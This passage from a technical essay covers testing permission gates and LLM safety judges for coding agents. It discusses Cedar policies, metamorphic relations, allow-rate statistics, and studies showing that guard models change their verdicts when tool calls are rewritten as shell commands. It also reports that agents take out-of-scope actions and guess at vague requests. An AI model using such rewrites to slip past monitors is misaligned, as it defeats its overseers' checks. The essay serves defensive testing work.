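If a careful reviewer approves 10% of dangerous commands (*m*) and rejects 5% of the rest (*f*), an error of one percentage point in *q* changes the estimate by 1.2 points. If a reviewer approves 86.4% of dangerous commands and rejects 3% of the rest, the same error changes it by more than nine points. Labels from careful reviewers are therefore usable, but a log of everyday approvals is nearly useless.

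This works only if the tester knows *m* and *f*. The tester can measure them for obvious dangers by planting commands, but not for ambiguous requests, where the reviewers' errors are hardest to define. An average also doesn't determine whether a gate should allow a particular branch to be deleted.

The alternative is to obtain the missing rule. Yang and colleagues recommend that users state the permitted scope in the request or in a lasting policy, and that agents ask when it is unclear. Once the user of the branch example has settled what "old" means and whose branches count, the answer fits in a Cedar policy:

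```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"coder",
  action == Action::"deleteBranch",
  resource is Branch
)
when {
  resource.owner == context.user &&
  resource.merged &&
  resource.lastCommit.offset(duration("90d")) < context.now
};
```

The agent may now delete the user's own branches if their changes are already in the main code and nobody has added to them for 90 days. A gate can enforce this rule without a language model, and a tester has a reference decision for every branch. Claude Code already accepts some rules like this. An organization can list the code repositories and storage locations that Anthropic's classifier should trust, and add actions it must never approve.

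Explicit limits also helped the agents themselves. When Yang and colleagues reran AmPermBench's 128 tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents attempted an out-of-scope action, and Claude Code's share of correct final results rose from 25% to 94%. But the researchers derived the limits from the benchmark's answers, so the limits were always complete and correct. A user writing limits in a hurry will sometimes leave out an important condition.

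Agents can't be relied on to notice what is missing. In a related experiment, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 2,208 versions of routine operations requests. When agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more 68% of the time if the request named its target exactly, but only 9% of the time with the vaguest targets. Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but barely changed their behaviour when a mistake would do more damage. The software around the model also made a difference, as the same model asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs in one coding tool and 10.5% in another.

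Asking the user questions can bring back the fatigue that auto mode was meant to relieve. For the branch request, the agent could ask once, before deleting anything, and list the branches with their owners and any unfinished work. The user's answer would cover exactly those branches, and the user could save the general part of it as a policy. This seems a better use of a person's attention than approving each command, and it gives a tester a definite answer to compare the agent's actions with. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many such questions a working day would require, so the number is unknown.

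## Partial checks when no reference answer exists

The user may never decide how long a branch must be idle before an agent can delete it, but a tester can still expect a permission checker to be consistent. If the checker lets the agent delete a branch idle for 60 days, it should also let the agent delete an otherwise identical branch idle for 90. If it allows the first deletion and blocks the second, at least one of those decisions is wrong, wherever the limit lies.

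Without a reference answer, the tester relies on a metamorphic relation, a rule for whether and how the output should change when the input changes in a known way.

### Where oracles come from

Barr and colleagues classify test oracles by where the tester gets information about correct behavior. A specified oracle comes from a formal specification, such as Cedar's Lean model. A derived oracle comes from other material, such as an earlier version of the program, a second implementation or the documentation. An implicit oracle catches obvious failures such as crashes. If no automatic oracle is available, a person has to judge the results, and the aim is to reduce that person's work. Barr and colleagues count metamorphic relations as derived oracles because testers usually infer them by studying the program.

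The method goes back to *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), which proposed it as a way to learn more from tests that had revealed no error. One of the paper's examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. The answer is hard to check in a large network, but if every link works in both directions, the distance from *a* to *c* must equal the distance from *c* to *a*. The tester can therefore swap the endpoints, run the program again and compare the distances. This relation may not hold if some links are one-way, so the tester has to know enough about the problem to choose a valid relation.

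In Barr and colleagues' terms, a valid relation gives an oracle that is complete, because correct answers always pass, but not sound, because two wrong answers can also satisfy the relation.

### Relations for permission decisions

Let *f* be the number of forbid policies that a request satisfies and *g* the number of permit policies. Cedar's authorizer follows the rule

allow ⇔ *f* = 0 and *g* ≥ 1.

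Adding a forbid policy can only raise *f*, and removing a permit policy can only lower *g*, so neither change can turn a deny into an allow. Other relations need more care:

| Change | Expected effect | Basis in Cedar | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a forbid policy | No new access | Follows from the authorizer's definition | In Rego, where the author decides how rules combine |
| Remove a permit policy | No new access | Follows from the authorizer's definition | In LeanGuard, if the removed rule was causing an error |
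| Reorder the policies | No change | One of the seven proved properties | In firewalls that apply the first matching rule |
| Rename a user everywhere | No change | Not one of the seven, but Cedar compares users only for identity | If a policy checks the text of a name, such as an email address |
| Add irrelevant text | No change | The evaluator never receives the text | If the text changes a fact that a policy uses |

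In LeanGuard, where an error leads to a deny, deleting a faulty permit rule can let another permit take effect.

Unlike removing a permit policy, removing a fact can create access, even in Cedar. For example, deleting Ben's `fraudFlag` attribute lets his refund through, and removing someone from a group of suspended employees can give them access.

A tester can add relations for a particular application. Under the shop's refund policies, a larger amount or a later date should never turn a deny into an allow. If a checker lets an agent delete ten branches together, it should probably let the agent delete any one of them alone. Someone who knows the application still has to confirm such relations, because an old branch might hold a release that the team deliberately keeps.

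### Comparing allow rates

A language model can break a relation by chance. If it allows a request with probability *a*, two independent runs on the same prompt disagree with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), which is 18% when *a* is 0.9. Barr and colleagues note that checking for equal outputs is usually not enough for programs that vary, and describe statistical versions of the method. For an authorization judge, the tester can compare allow rates. If *a* is the rate for the original prompt and *a*′ the rate for the changed one, the relations become

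*a*′ = *a* for changes that should have no effect, and

*a*′ ≤ *a* for changes that should create no new access.

Suppose a judge works from a page of general rules for coding agents, none of which defines an old branch. It allows one particular deletion in 60 of 200 runs. The tester makes five changes to the prompt, one at a time, and runs each version 200 times. To compare two versions, the tester calculates

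*z* = (*a*′ − *a*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*)(1/200 + 1/200)),

using the observed rates, where *q* is the share of allows in all 400 runs. With irrelevant text added, the judge allows the deletion 92 times, so *q* is 0.38 and *z* is 0.16/0.0485, or 3.30. If the text really had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about once in 1,000 such tests.

| Change | Allows in 200 runs | *z* | *p*-value | Threshold |
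|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text added | 92 | 3.30 | 0.001 | 0.0100 |
| Rules reordered | 80 | 2.10 | 0.036 | 0.0125 |
| Permit rule removed | 66 | 0.65 | 0.26 | not needed |
| User renamed | 64 | 0.43 | 0.67 | not needed |
| Forbid rule added | 50 | −1.12 | 0.87 | not needed |

For the permit and forbid rules, only an increase counts as a violation, so their *p*-values are one-sided.

The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Bhardwaj uses in AgentAssay, sorts the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. These thresholds keep the chance of any false alarm across the five tests to at most 5%, even though all five comparisons share the same 200 original runs. In this example, the effect of the irrelevant text remains significant after the correction, but the effect of reordering, which would otherwise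 have counted as a violation, does not.

The other relations may still be false. Even without the correction, 200 runs per version give a 90% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 15 percentage points or more.

The example also gives a minimum error rate. Across the original prompt and the one with irrelevant text, the judge allowed the deletion in 38% of runs. It was wrong in 38% of runs if the right answer is deny, and in 62% if the right answer is allow. Its error rate is therefore at least 38%, provided that the deletion has a single right answer.

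### Experiments with tool calls and safety policies

None of the experiments described here applied these relations to authorization decisions. The closest experiment tested guards, which are models that judge whether an agent's tool call is safe. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) gave eleven guards tool calls rewritten as Python code and as shell commands. A program rewrote the calls, then parsed each result to confirm that it contained exactly the original tool and arguments. To measure ordinary variation, the experiment also included placebo changes, such as adding spaces at the end.

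On 868 harmless calls from AgentDojo, the shell form had these effects:

| Guard | Harmless calls blocked, original form | Change with shell form |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 points |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 points |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 points |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 points |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0 |

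The first five are specialized guards. Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent normally judge whole plans or sequences of actions, so their high error rates may be partly due to the test setup. TS-Guard was doing its usual task, and it blocked 196 harmless calls that it had previously allowed.

The effect disappeared for these rewritten calls when a 40-line parser restored their original form before they reached the guard. An operator who uses a model as a judge could also convert every call to one standard form first, though arbitrary agent-written code would be harder to convert.

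An average rate can hide changes that cancel out. With the shell form, Llama 4 Maverick reversed 2.6% more of its AgentDojo verdicts than with the placebo, but neither of its error rates changed significantly. A tester who runs many different requests in two versions can catch such changes by counting the reversals in each direction as well as comparing the totals.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded the rules instead of changing the action, and three people checked that the meaning stayed the same. Their LLM judges read a written safety policy and a record of an agent's behaviour, then judged the behaviour safe or unsafe. The test closest to reordering rules moved the exceptions to the front of the policy. This reversed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond the rate seen when the same prompt was rerun, but it had no such effect on GPT-5.6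 Sol, the strongest model tested. Different rewordings reversed 7% to 9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, but rerunning an identical prompt changed its verdict 6.8% of the time.

Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, reversed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts. Those figures apparently include ordinary variation.

Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should make verdicts more favourable. Depending on the model, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, and all but one of the 516 changes across five models were from unsafe to safe. The judges responded far more to this change than to wording changes that should not have mattered, although some responded to those too. This casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength.

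When an agent takes actions, the tester can compare the final state of the system instead of the text of the reply. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) did this with 20 tasks in areas including customer support and online shopping. Agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 96.9% of runs with the original instructions and 88.1% when the instructions included rewording, distracting details and corrections. The test measured task completion, not whether the agents stayed within their permissions.

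### False alarms

A violation is evidence of a mistake only if the relation holds for that input. In the largest of these studies, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on three older models, using tasks such as answering questions and judging the sentiment of a text. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests. The researchers checked more than 900 violations by hand and found that only 62% were real faults.

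The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the meaning too much or too little. One test misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" and expected the same answer to a question about Chile. Other false alarms came from comparing free-form answers, which isn't necessary when the output is an allow-or-deny decision. Changing a structured request with a program also seems safer than asking a language model to paraphrase it, because a parser can check that nothing else has changed.

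Some violations probably had little to do with the changes to the input. In tests where the input stayed the same, 10% of comparisons still failed. When Cho and colleagues reran all the failed tests nine more times, only 28% failed on all ten runs.

### Consistent but wrong

A judge that always denies or always allows satisfies all five relations in the branch example, because its allow rate is the same in every version.

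To catch such judges, the tester needs to change the rules in ways that force a particular answer. Adding a rule that forbids everything must produce a deny, and replacing all the rules with one that permits everything must produce an allow. Because the right answers are known, these are ordinary tests, and they show whether the judge uses its rules at all. Weng and colleagues' strict and lenient policies have a similar purpose, since a judge that ignored the policy would pass every test that only rewords it.

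Forced answers still don't catch a consistent misreading of a rule. The refund policies with the misplaced limit pay Ben $120 despite the fraud flag, yet they satisfy every relation suggested for refunds, because neither raising the amount nor adding a fraud flag ever creates access under them. A model that always counts the 90 days from delivery can also give the same wrong answer however the tester reorders the rules or renames the customer. In about 27% of Cho and colleagues' tests, the relation held although the model's original answer was wrong.

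Stability can therefore be a poor guide to quality. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on reworded versions of 19 science and mathematics problems. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B, kept nearly the same score in 79.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% for Hermes-4-70B. But Hermes had the higher average score, 0.67 to 0.51. The scores measure only how closely an answer's wording resembles a reference solution, so they are a rough guide to correctness.

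### Disagreement between models

Another check is to compare two models' decisions on the same case, much as McKeeman compared compilers. In Weng and colleagues' tests, pairs of models agreed on 63% to 88% of verdicts, although half the cases from one of the two benchmarks were deliberately ambiguous.

Let the models' error rates be *e*₁ and *e*₂, and let *b* be the share of requests that both get wrong. If every request has one right answer, they disagree on a share

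*D* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*b*.

The average of their error rates is therefore at least *D*/2, but *D* doesn't give an upper limit. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of requests:

| Both wrong | Models disagree | Wrong share of agreed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 18% | 1.2% |
| 6% | 8% | 6.5% |
| 10% (identical errors) | 0% | 10% |

As the models share more errors, they disagree less often and the decisions they agree on become less reliable. Shared errors occurred in both Knight and Leveson's programs and Oathpost's two engines.

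Disagreement is still a useful reason to send a request to a person. The system can deny the action until that person decides, so a disagreement never grants access by itself. Metamorphic relations can serve the same purpose in live use, as Chen and colleagues intended. The system could judge each request twice, with the rules in a different order the second time, and refer it to a person if the decision changes. For phone permissions, Groschupp and colleagues suggest referring a decision to the user when the model assigns a low probability to its own answer. This needs only one model, but it misses wrong answers to which the model assigns a high probability.

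None of these signals measures the error rate among the requests that pass. To estimate it, a reliable reviewer has to judge a random sample of those requests without seeing the models' answers. If the reviewer agrees with the models on all 300 sampled requests, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate for similar requests.
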